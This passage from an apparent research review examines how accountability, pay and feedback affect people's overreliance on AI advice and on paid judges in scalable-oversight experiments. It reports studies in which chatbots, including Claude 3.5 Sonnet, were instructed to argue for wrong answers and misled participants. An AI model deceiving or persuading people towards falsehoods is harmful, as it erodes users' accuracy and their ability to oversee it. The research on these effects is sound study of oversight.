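*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed this research and concluded that only special kinds of accountability make people think harder and more self-critically. Accountability works best when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose views they don't know. That person should be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be more interested in how they reached the judgment than in how it turned out. In a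 2017 interview with Government Executive, Tetlock added that people need to respect this audience and must not feel pressed to defend what they have already said or done. He thinks most forms of accountability don't improve judgment.

A reviewer who knows what her audience thinks can just agree with it. If she learns that she must explain a decision only after making it, she can put her effort into excuses. An audience that judges only results needs to know the right answer, and it may blame her for a careful decision that turned out badly.

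In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested the effects of timing and of knowing the audience's views. They asked 325 people for their thoughts and positions on affirmative action, university tuition, capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some answered anonymously. Others expected to justify their positions to another participant, whose views were unknown, known to be liberal or known to be conservative. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, and half afterwards. Coders rated the complexity of the thoughts from 1 to 7, where 1 meant seeing only one side of an issue and 3 meant seeing two sides without connecting them.

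| Expected discussion partner | Complexity of thoughts written before taking a position | Complexity of thoughts written after taking a position | Position taken after writing thoughts (7 = most liberal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 |

People who were accountable to a partner whose views they didn't know wrote the most complex thoughts, but only if they hadn't yet taken a position. Once people had taken a position, accountability made their thinking simpler, because they concentrated on reasons why they were right. People who knew their partner's views and had time to think first moved towards those views.

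Even the most thoughtful group averaged only about 2 on the complexity scale, and since the four issues had no right answers, the experiment can't show whether these people judged better. According to Lerner and Tetlock, extra thought reduces errors when people have been neglecting evidence in front of them. Like the huge bonuses in Nairobi, it does little for people who don't know the rule a problem requires. It can also increase errors when the wrong answer is the easiest to justify. Hall (2015) notes research linking accountability to more stereotyping of older people and to wasted resources.

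### A manager who favours the AI

Suppose the reviewer reports to the manager who bought the AI and often praises it. She knows that approving its answers will please him, so she can expect fewer questions if she does. Her approval may still be sincere. In Tetlock and colleagues' experiment, people moved towards their partner's views only if they wrote down their thoughts first, and the thoughts they wrote explained much of the shift. They seem to have imagined how the partner saw the issue and partly persuaded themselves. The reviewer may likewise look for and find reasons why the AI could be right.

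Experienced professionals also adapt to their audience. In *Do the Right Thing* (1999), staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to rather than the most accurate information.

An accountable reviewer may also defend her own past decisions. If she has approved hundreds of the AI's answers, finding a fault in the next one may suggest that she missed the same fault before. If a company records her own answer before showing her the AI's, she may defend hers even when the AI's is better, which could make the final answer worse.

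### Accountability for work with automated aids

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested accountability in the flight simulation described earlier. Students steered with a joystick, watched four gauges and followed their position on a map, while an automated aid announced events and told them how to respond. In one of the experiments that Skitka reported to NASA, the aid gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted. Students knew that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid was not, but on average they followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 23% of them followed all six. Overestimating the aid's accuracy can't explain this, because they estimated that its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

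In the accountability experiment, students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission than students who weren't held accountable. Accountability for other parts of the job didn't have this benefit. So accountability may direct people's attention as well as increase their effort. For example, a reviewer who has to justify how many answers she reviews in an hour has a reason to check less.

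*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), an early account of this research, reports fewer errors among people who "perceived themselves as accountable". This is weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly assigned groups, because people who feel accountable may differ in other ways from people who don't.

Mosier and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed to report an event or gave a wrong instruction. The accountability the experimenters imposed had no significant effect. In a later analysis, however, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors.

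Conscientious pilots may both check more and feel more accountable, even if neither causes the other. As an invented example, suppose half the pilots are conscientious and check the automation 80% of the time, while the others check it 40% of the time, whatever anyone tells them. If 80% of the conscientious pilots and 20% of the others say they feel accountable, the pilots who feel accountable will check 72% of the time and the rest 48%. This 24-point gap would appear even though feeling accountable changed nobody's behaviour. Pilots who knew they had flown carefully may also have been more willing to say afterwards that they felt accountable. And because the researchers made this comparison after the main test had failed, the result is more likely to be due to chance.

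The null result for imposed accountability isn't conclusive either. Pilots are held accountable for their flying throughout their careers, so the experiment may have added little to the accountability they already felt.

When the pilots described how they had made their decisions, they also tended to remember seeing evidence they would have expected but that wasn't there. An overseer could make the same mistake when she explains why she approved an AI's answer. To learn how she decided, a company would do better to log the evidence she opened than to rely on her memory.

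Accountability may help more when the aid is poor. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss had 52 students identify enemies in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. Each combination of reliability and accountability had only about 13 students, so the result needs repeating. People also see a 60% accurate aid fail much more often than a 95% accurate AI, so they get more reminders to check it.

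For a master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) reviewed the subject and found only two published studies of accountability in work with automation. Wilkins was concerned that earlier researchers had stayed in the room as authority figures, and so ran a 40-person experiment without one. Participants played a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. Expecting an interview changed how many resources people shared with their partner and what each side scored, but had no significant effect on their combined score.

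### Being told that one is responsible

People may check less when they share a task with a machine because they feel less responsible for it. *Check the box!* (2023), a study of AI in hiring, compares this to groups of people, where members often leave the work to each other. It cites an experiment in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as individuals. Instruction about automation bias improved their performance more than prompts to verify the automation did.

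*Check the box!* tested whether stressing responsibility would help. Its 93 participants, nine in ten of them full-time students, selected five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that rated the applicants. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose academic title it had not recognised. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' details.

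A control group received basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that participants should check all relevant information. A third group read that European data protection law obliged them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

| Average result | Control | Warned of errors | Told they were responsible |
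|---|---|---|---|
| Said they checked because they felt responsible (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.70 | 3.50 |
| Visits to detailed pages, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Right applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The warning led people to look at more detailed pages for the first job and to spend longer on the most detailed information for the second. They rated their own decisions more highly than the control group rated theirs, but they chose no better. People who read about their responsibility said they felt more responsible, but they did not check significantly more or choose better. This makes it less likely that feeling accountable made the pilots more careful.

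All groups scored over four out of five, which left little room for improvement. With about 30 people per group, the experiment could also have missed a small benefit. *Check the box!* also suggests that people in any experiment expect someone to evaluate them, and that accountability for outcomes works less well than accountability for process. The second explanation doesn't fit this experiment well, because the participants knew they would have to explain their reasoning. But they expected only a set of questions, which may worry people less than a conversation with a well-informed person who can challenge their answers.

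### When others can see how often someone uses the AI

An overseer may feel accountable even if nobody asks her to explain anything, because an AI system can record every answer she accepts and her employer can read the record. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) tested how being observed in this way affects decisions by hiring 450 American freelancers through Upwork, who believed they were doing an ordinary job. One freelancer later withdrew their data.

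Each worker sorted 50 blurred photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "truck". They chose a category, saw the AI's recommendation, and could keep their answer or switch to the AI's. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. The job paid $10, and 30% of workers would receive an offer to do it again for $20, based partly on a personnel specialist's assessment.

In the control group, workers knew that the specialist would see only their final accuracy. In the other groups, they knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told everyone that the specialist was instructed to judge who would be most accurate if they repeated the same task with the AI's help, so workers had good reason to use the AI as well as they could.

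| Result | Reliance private | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it differed from theirs | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers more accurate than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

The small difference in accuracy before the workers saw the AI's answer could easily be due to chance. When their reliance was visible, workers spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but they didn't improve it or get better at deciding when to follow the AI. Almog took the control group's results and randomly reversed 14% of the decisions to switch to the AI's answer. The AI's help had raised the control group's accuracy by 23.8 points. The random reversals reduced that gain to 20.4 points, almost the same as the 20.3 points in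 the groups whose reliance was visible. Workers in those groups looked more independent because they rejected more of the AI's answers, but their judgments contained no more information.

Even the control group relied on the AI too little. If they had always followed it, they would have been right 85% of the time, and no worker was that accurate alone.

Almog tried to remove the workers' concern about their reputation by telling some of them that the specialist had received assurances of every candidate's strong record on Upwork. Heavy use of the AI should then have done less to damage their reputation, but these workers relied on it as little as those who weren't told. Many said that the assurances had raised the specialist's expectations, and that they tried to meet them by using the AI less.

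Their fears may have been justified. Almog later asked rehired workers to rate 20 of their colleagues, and tied part of the raters' pay to how accurate a colleague would be in the next round. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a colleague's rating by about one point, while an extra percentage point of reliance lowered it by 0.36. So switching to the AI's answer three times lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one mistake did.

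After the task, workers also chose a compliment to appear in their public feedback. Among those who thought future employers would read only about the task, 12% wanted the feedback to mention confidence in their own judgment, compared with 26% of those who thought employers would also see whether they had used the AI more than average. Pay isn't the only motive, since Almog found in a companion experiment that people used the AI less when others could see their reliance, even if the observers' opinions had no financial consequences.

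The workers didn't have to justify their decisions, so this wasn't a full test of accountability. The experiment does show that having an audience can make people less accurate, even when they know the audience wants accuracy. Reviewers whose job is to check an AI could have a stronger reason to avoid looking dependent on it. If a company publishes each reviewer's override rate as evidence of diligence, reviewers can raise their rates by rejecting the AI's correct answers.

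### Feeling responsible when the AI limits the choice

A company can also weaken an overseer's sense of responsibility through the system's design. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings warns that accountability could erode if computers reduce people's sense of moral agency. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how much choice people need to feel responsible.

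In one experiment, 274 participants watched ten videos from a self-flying delivery drone. In each video, the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather, and participants had seven seconds to choose an action. An AI removed options it considered unsafe and left six, four, two or one. Participants could also reject every option. In the first nine videos, the AI always left the right action available. In the last one, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they, the AI and its developer were.

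Participants who had only one option felt less responsible than those who had two, four or six, and feelings of responsibility did not differ significantly among those three groups. People with one option also felt that they understood the situation less well and had done less to cause the crash. But they made the most accurate decisions in the first nine videos, because the AI had already removed every wrong action.

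The experiment measured only what people felt. Nobody could have prevented the drone's final crash, yet people with six options felt more responsible for it than people with one. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering "pseudo-choices", which make people feel responsible without giving them any real influence. An overseer who can technically reject an AI's answer but has no time to examine it is in a similar position.

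### Checking the evidence or avoiding blame

Accountability could reduce overreliance by making people check the evidence. It could also lead them to choose whatever they can most easily defend. In the flight simulation, both effects favoured the same decision. The gauges were always right and in full view, so a student who had to justify her accuracy could hardly defend following the aid when it contradicted them. Most overseers of a capable AI lack such a reliable source. Having to justify their decisions makes them worry about how those decisions will look, but doesn't help them judge the AI's answers.

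Almog's results fit a desire for a defensible decision much better than an effort to check more carefully. People who were mainly checking more carefully should have rejected more wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones, but the participants' extra rejections were no better than random. The auditors in Ashton's study, who gained less from a decision aid when they had to justify their predictions, may also have preferred their own reasons to a formula's output.

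On questions she knows well, the reviewer from earlier sections is right in about 72% of her disagreements with the 95% accurate AI, so the company wants her to overrule it. But if her manager blames her three times as much for rejecting a right answer as for approving a wrong one, overruling the AI brings her an expected 0.84 units of blame (28% × 3), while approving its answer brings her 0.72 (72% × 1). Approving therefore minimises her expected blame, even after she has checked carefully and concluded that the AI is probably wrong.

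An audience that dislikes the AI can do more damage. When the reviewer disagrees with the AI on unfamiliar questions, she is right only about 8% of the time. But if people blame her twelve times as much for approving a wrong answer as for rejecting a right one, perhaps because an approved error could reach the newspapers, she is blamed least if she overrules the AI every time they disagree. Her accuracy on those questions then falls from 95% to 63%, adding 256 wrong answers for every thousand questions she reviews. The law can create a similar imbalance for doctors by making it riskier to depart from an AI's advice than to follow it, or the reverse.

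## Experiments with wrong AI answers, money and feedback

A chatbot explains its wrong answers as fluently as its right ones, and a person who doubts an answer often has only her own reasoning to check it with. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested whether money and feedback help people reject wrong answers. Across three experiments, nearly 1,400 participants answered seven trick questions like the bat-and-ball problem, where a wrong answer comes to mind at once. Most had a ChatGPT window beside each question, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half the questions and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time.

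The first experiment offered neither bonuses nor feedback. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. People who had it got 71.0% right when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened the chat on just over half of the questions. When they opened it and its answer was wrong, they adopted that answer 79.8% of the time. Having the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although half of its answers were wrong.

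### Pay and feedback on trick questions

The third experiment had 450 online participants. About half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had been right. The others got no bonus and no feedback. Everyone answered one of the seven questions, chosen at random, without the chatbot.

| Result | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
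|---|---|---|
| Right answers without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Right answers when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Right answers when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Rejected a right answer after opening the chat | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Rejected a wrong answer after opening the chat | 20.0% | 42.3% |

People with pay and feedback rejected wrong answers twice as often and right answers less often, so they hadn't just become more suspicious. But they improved even more on the question they answered alone. A wrong chatbot answer lowered accuracy, compared with answering unaided, by 11.7 points without pay and feedback and by 18.7 points with them. This gap grew by 7 points, which could be chance (a rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a standard error of about 5), but nothing suggests that the gap closed.

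The same people received both the money and the feedback, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Feedback probably accounted for much of the improvement. In Nairobi, a bonus of $130 raised accuracy on similar questions by 10 points, while here 20 cents and feedback raised unaided accuracy by 22 points. The two groups of participants were very different, and some in the online study may have looked up answers despite instructions not to. Still, someone who gives the obvious answer to a trick question and immediately learns that it was wrong has reason to distrust the next obvious answer.

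That lesson would also protect her from the chatbot, whose wrong answer was always the obvious one. She could reject that answer because she had become better at trick questions, not better at checking an AI. The lesson would help an overseer less if the AI's mistakes were less predictable.

The rejection rates cover only questions on which people opened the chat, so the 42.3% leaves out questions they solved alone. If pay led confident people to open the chat to confirm their own answers, the rejection rate would rise even if nobody got better at spotting errors. The accuracy figures avoid this problem because they include every question. Accuracy also rose, by about 15 points when the chatbot was wrong.

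Shaw and Nave also separated people who opened the chat at least twice from those who opened it once or never. When the chatbot was wrong, pay and feedback raised the frequent users' accuracy from 26.8% to 40.6% and the others' from 41.9% to 59.9%. Even with pay and feedback, frequent users did slightly worse on these questions than unpaid people with no chatbot (42.4%). Ability may explain part of the difference, since people who find the questions hard have more reason to ask for help.

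People's confidence was little help in spotting the chatbot's errors. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after each answer. They were more confident on questions where the chatbot was available (82% against 78% without it), and no less confident when it was wrong than when it was right. A proper scoring rule can make people report their doubts, but these participants had few. Their ratings still had some value, because more confident answers were more likely to be right.

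Saving effort doesn't fully explain why people adopted the wrong answers. In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per question, which made it harder to work out an answer. Under the accept-or-solve model, this should have increased deference, but people who opened the chat followed its wrong answers about as often under time pressure (72.3%) as without it (74.6%).

### When declining to answer would have paid more

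An overseer who doesn't know whether an answer is right can say so, and the company can then send the case to a specialist. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still admit they don't know when an AI offers them an answer. The study asked participants about small visual details in six films, such as the colour of a turtle or the hairstyle of a baker's apprentice, and let them decline any question. The researchers chose details that few people would remember and that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

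In the first two experiments, which offered no money for accuracy, people without the AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions. People who could consult it declined 6% and 3%. The next three experiments, with over 800 participants each, offered money to half of the participants. Those participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Study 2 stated this rule once and asked people how confident they were after each question. Study 3 repeated the rule with every question and dropped the confidence ratings. Study 4 did the same but displayed the AI's answer automatically instead of letting people request it.

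| Result, without money → with money | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, no AI | 28% → 33% | 28% → 27% | 27% → 27% |
| Right answers, with AI | 10% → 17% | 11% → 16% | 7% → 14% |
| Declined to answer, no AI | 17% → 21% | 32% → 41% | 35% → 39% |
| Declined to answer, with AI | 1% → 2% | 2% → 8% | 1% → 7% |
| Questions on which people asked the AI, out of six | 5.4 → 4.9 | 5.3 → 4.5 | shown automatically |

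With money at stake, people asked the AI less often and gave more right answers. Accuracy also rose in Study 4, where everyone saw the AI's answer, so asking less can't fully explain the improvement, and some participants must have overruled the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether these participants looked the answers up elsewhere.

Even so, people with the AI rarely declined, which cost them money. In Study 3, people with both the AI and the bonus got 16% of the questions right, declined 8% and got 76% wrong, which amounts to an average loss of about 36 cents over six questions. People with the bonus but no AI lost about 3 cents, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

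The payment rule helps explain why money had so little effect. A right answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one cost 10 cents, so answering was worthwhile whenever a person thought they were more than 50% likely to be right. Raising both amounts to $10 might have made people think harder, but it wouldn't have changed that threshold. In Study 2, people who had the AI and the bonus were 73.5% confident on average, so by their own estimate they expected to gain nearly 5 cents from each answer. If a wrong answer had cost 90 cents and a right one had still earned 10, the threshold would have been 90%, and declining would have looked much better to them.

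Money increased the share of questions people declined by a similar number of percentage points with and without the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted a smaller increase when the AI was available. The proportional increase was larger with the AI. In Study 3, the share of questions declined with the AI more than quadrupled, but it started at 2%, so declining remained rare.

### An AI that was almost always wrong

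Following an AI that is usually right can be the best policy, as it is for the reviewer in the earlier examples. To rule out this explanation for deference, Marcoccia and colleagues chose an AI that was almost always wrong. They argue that people who followed it and stopped saying "I don't know" can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool.

But participants didn't know how unreliable the tool was. They had presumably met chatbots that were right much more often, and they got no feedback. Someone who can't remember the film and believes chatbots are usually right has good reason, given that belief, to repeat the answer. So it is unclear how much of this was overreliance by Guo and colleagues' standard, which takes into account what a person could know. Newer models also did better on these questions. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash,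 all three failed on the question about a character's car but often got the others right.

The experiments offer better evidence that people set aside their own knowledge. When no money was offered, people who had the AI got 9.2% of the questions right on average, compared with 27.5% for people who didn't. If they had used the AI only on questions they would otherwise have declined to answer, they would have got about as many right as people without it.

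The marking scheme weakens this evidence. It accepted vague answers, so "a car" counted as right on the vehicle question, while the AI's stored answers all named a specific wrong model, such as a Fiat 500. People without the AI could therefore earn the point with a vague guess that people with the AI had no reason to make. That question alone is worth 17 percentage points, nearly the whole difference between the groups, although nobody has reported how many people gave a vague answer.

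The stored answers also suggest how much people copied. In Studies 2 to 4, the AI gave one of three stored answers to each question, chosen at random. Of these 18 answers, two could count as right under the marking scheme: a green turtle and a white football kit with blue trim. Someone who copied every answer would therefore score at most about 11% on average. Groups with the AI but no bonus scored between 7% and 11%, about what copying alone would produce. Groups with the AI and a bonus scored between 14% and 17%, so the bonus added roughly one right answer for every 14 questions.

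### A bonus for working alone

Holstein and colleagues tested the bonus from their model, an extra payment to people for solving a question themselves. The 180 participants each had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. Each image appeared beside the AI's answer and one of four confidence levels. Participants could accept the answer or press a button to solve the image themselves on a screen without the AI's answer.

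The baseline group earned 6 pence for every right answer. A second group earned 3 pence for a right answer and another 3 if they had chosen to solve the image. A third group also earned 3 pence for a right answer, but received a bonus of 6 pence for solving an image only if the AI's confidence was below 50%. Participants in every group could earn at most £1.80 in bonuses and rewards.

The AI was right on half of the images. It got ten right that people found hard, and ten wrong that people found easier. On the remaining ten, people and the AI did about equally well.

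| Result | Baseline | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Right answers, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accepted the AI's answer where the AI was better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Right answers where the AI was better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
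| Right answers where people were better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Holstein and colleagues interpret the second row as evidence that people "solved" images by copying the AI to collect the bonus. But the row also includes people who worked out an image themselves and agreed with the AI, which would happen more often as people solved more images. One participant wrote of taking the bonus "If I was pretty sure and the AI backed it up", which sounds more like agreement than copying.

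The images on which the AI was better give stronger evidence of copying. The AI was right about all of them, so every correct answer matched its own. With a bonus on every image, people accepted the AI's answer on far fewer of these images (29.7%, down from 73.4%), yet slightly more of their final answers matched it. When people chose to solve these images themselves, they were correct about 30% of the time in the baseline group and about 77% of the time with the bonus. A three-pence bonus is unlikely to have made people that much better at recognising distorted images, but they could have done that well by remembering the AI's answer for a few seconds.

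A company that measured reliance by how often people pressed "accept" would conclude that the bonus had made its staff far more independent, even though they copied the AI's answers about as often as before.

The targeted bonus appears to have worked better. It led people to solve more of the images on which the AI was unsure, and they got more right answers on the images where people were better than the AI. But this group also found the task more mentally demanding and completed fewer images. Multiplying average accuracy by the number of images completed gives about 15.4 right answers per person, compared with 16.3 in the baseline group and 17.0 in the group with a bonus on every image. Because the targeted bonus depended on the AI's stated confidence, people earned nothing extra for catching a mistake the AI had made confidently.

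### Checking the statistics

The accuracy differences in this experiment are much less certain than the published tests suggest. Holstein and colleagues report a t value of 133 for the fall in reliance when every image carried a bonus. A t value is a difference divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 usually count as significant. Values above 100 are implausible for groups of 60 people whose behaviour varied this much.

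The likely cause is how they weighted participants. Some people completed more images than others, so each person's weight was n/[p(1 − p)], where n is the number of images completed and p is the share the person got right (or, for reliance, the share accepted). Someone who completed 25 images and got 64% right has a weight of about 109, and 60 such people have a total weight of about 6,500.

Judging by the published results, the tests seem to have treated these weights as a number of people. With two groups of equal size n, t is about d × √(n/2), where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The targeted bonus raised accuracy by d = 0.087, and the reported t of 5.04 would require about 6,700 people per group. With the actual 60 per group, t would be about 0.5, well short of significance. Even the largest accuracy gains, on the ten images where people were better than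 the AI and the ten where the AI was better, had a d of about 0.25, which would give a t of about 1.4.

The changes in reliance remain significant after this correction. For the bonus on every image, d was 1.59, which gives a t of about 8.7 with 60 people per group. The increase in answers that matched the AI's after people chose to solve is about as large. So the experiment provides strong evidence that bonuses change which button people press, but only weak evidence that either bonus changes accuracy.

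The weighting also probably exaggerates the fall in reliance, because it counts people who always or never accepted the AI's answers most heavily. If we instead average the published figures for the three sets of ten images, reliance still falls substantially, from 48% to 21% with a bonus on every image and to 33% with the targeted bonus. This method puts the accuracy gain from the targeted bonus at about four percentage points, compared with one in the weighted averages.

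### Paid quiz takers and a persuasive chatbot

In all of these experiments, the AI gave its answer with at most a short explanation. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had the AI argue with people in a live chat. Participants answered ten two-choice questions about general knowledge, invented facts and events in the following two weeks. Some worked alone. The others chatted about each question with either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was randomly instructed to steer them towards the right or the wrong answer. Those who chatted knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that its input might not be helpful.

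| Condition | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% |
| Human argued for the right answer | 78.0% |
| Claude argued for the right answer | 82.4% |
| Human argued for the wrong answer | 62.4% |
| Claude argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% |

The most accurate quiz takers won £10, twice the basic fee. About one in fourteen of those with a partner received this prize, so people who expected to finish in the middle had little to gain from one more right answer. The human persuaders could also win £10 for being persuasive, but Claude was still better at misleading people. As in the other experiments, quiz takers who chatted with Claude were more confident (79%) than those who worked alone (67%).

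Laziness is a poor explanation for these results. Quiz takers with a partner had to spend at least two minutes on each question and exchange several messages, so they saved no time by giving in. They also weren't allowed to search the web, so a larger prize might have made them consider Claude's arguments more carefully, but it wouldn't have given them new facts to test those arguments against.

Participants may have learned a little from the conversations, even though they received no feedback during the quiz. On the first question, they followed Claude's steering about 13 percentage points more often than a human's, and this gap shrank by about one point with each further question. Someone who knew the answer to a question and saw Claude argue for the wrong one had a reason to doubt it next time.

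All the quiz takers had a chance to win the prize, so the experiment can't show how money changed their susceptibility. It does show that a persuasive AI can lower people's accuracy by 15 percentage points even when they have a financial reason to be right. Claude deliberately argued for falsehoods, as in consultancy, so an AI that makes honest mistakes might mislead people less.

### How error rates and small payments shape the results

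The four studies varied different things, which makes it hard to compare the effects of money across them.

| Study | Share of AI answers that were wrong | What differed between the groups | Reward for a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, third experiment | About half | Pay and feedback together | 20 cents and a lottery entry |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Studies 2–4 | Almost all | Gains and losses; access to the AI | 10 cents |
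| Holstein and colleagues | Half | Which right answers earned a bonus | 3 to 9 pence |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | About half argued for the wrong side | Who the partner was, if any | A better chance of £10 |

High error rates let researchers observe many wrong answers without running many trials, but they also make independence look more valuable than it would be with a better AI. We estimated from the published averages how accurate an AI must be for access to it to help people on balance. Among Shaw and Nave's unpaid participants, the chatbot raised accuracy by 26 points when it was right and lowered it by 12 when it was wrong, so access would help if the chatbot were right more than 31% of the time. The threshold is 53% for participants with pay and feedback, who did better alone, and 55% for the quiz takers who chatted with Claude. An AI that is 95% accurate is far above all three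 thresholds.

Suppose people behaved as they did in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, but the chatbot was right 95% of the time. Pay and feedback would raise their accuracy from about 67% to 79%. Of that 12.6-point gain, 12 points would come from questions where the chatbot was right, and less than one point from catching its errors. Someone who always copied the chatbot's answer would get 95% right. An employer interested only in accuracy would want these people to rely on the chatbot more, even though the same payments had made them twice as likely to reject its mistakes.

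People would probably behave differently with a better AI, partly because feedback on a very accurate AI would mostly teach them to trust it. Suppose a person follows the AI on her first three questions and learns each time whether it was right. If the AI is wrong half the time, she has an 88% chance of seeing at least one error. That chance falls to 14% if the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and to 3% if it is wrong 1% of the time.

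The quiz takers' basic fee came to roughly $13 an hour, so 10 cents pays for less than half a minute of work. If a payment this small fails to make people check an answer, a larger one might still succeed. When a small payment does change behaviour, as it did in the film experiments, it may work partly because a reminder about gains and losses makes people more attentive. A company might then get much of the benefit without paying more, though employees who see the same reminder every day could learn to ignore it.

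Testing pay and feedback with a realistically accurate AI would take much more of each participant's time. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, the chatbot's answer was wrong on about 1,350 questions, three for each of the 450 participants. If the AI were right 99% of the time, each participant would have to answer 300 questions to produce the same number of wrong answers, which would take about five hours at a minute per question.

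## Scalable-oversight experiments with paid judges

Since 2022, researchers have tried several ways of paying and scoring judges in scalable-oversight experiments, mainly to encourage careful work. They have seldom compared these methods with each other.

### A bonus for admitting doubt

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, changed their bonus partway through the experiment. Sixteen freelancers judged two-choice questions about stories, answering each question twice with five minutes for each judgment. They always saw short quotes chosen to support each answer. On some questions they also saw arguments for both answers before their first judgment and counter-arguments before their second. The professional writers who wrote the counter-arguments earned 75 cents for winning a judge over to a wrong answer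 and 20 cents for a right one.

Judges answered on a slider with seven positions, and the middle position meant abstaining. The table shows the bonus for each response.

| Response | First scheme: right / wrong | Second scheme: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | +15 cents either way | +20 cents either way |
| Slightly confident | +30 / −5 cents | +35 / −17 cents |
| Moderately confident | +45 / −30 cents | +40 / −33 cents |
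| Fully confident | +60 / −60 cents | +45 / −55 cents |

Parrish and colleagues designed the first scheme so that judges would do best to abstain unless they were at least 60% sure, and the second so that they would do best to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. (The exact break-even points are about 57% and 71%.) These were the judges' first answers to each question, before any counter-arguments:

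| Condition | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments and quotes, first scheme | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| Arguments and quotes, second scheme | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% |
| Quotes only, first scheme | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| Quotes only, second scheme | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% |

Judges made fewer mistakes under the second scheme mostly because they answered fewer questions. Neither the scheme nor the arguments significantly changed their accuracy on the questions they answered.

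The judges seem to have chosen sensibly when to abstain. If the questions were equally hard under both schemes, judges who saw the arguments gave about 12 fewer right answers and 7 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions under the second scheme. The answers they withheld would therefore have been right about 63% of the time, or 64% if we pool the first and second answers, with and without arguments. An answer with that chance of being right was worth giving under the first scheme but not under the second.

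The new bonus may not have caused the improvement, however. In a survey before the change, several judges said they avoided abstaining because they disliked looking indecisive or thought their job was to pick an answer. When Parrish and colleagues introduced the bonus, they also told judges that deciding when to abstain was a key part of the task, and promised not to drop anyone for abstaining often. A judge who was 65% sure gained only about three cents by abstaining instead of choosing "slightly confident", so this message could easily have mattered more than the money. The judges had also had more practice by then, and there were only sixteen of them.

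In Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz, the bonus made answering worthwhile at any confidence above 50%, and people who had an AI's answer rarely abstained. By contrast, Parrish and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the reward for a right one, and abstentions more than tripled. A company that wants its overseers to send doubtful cases to a specialist could try the same change, along with the same reassurance.

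### Scores that didn't affect pay

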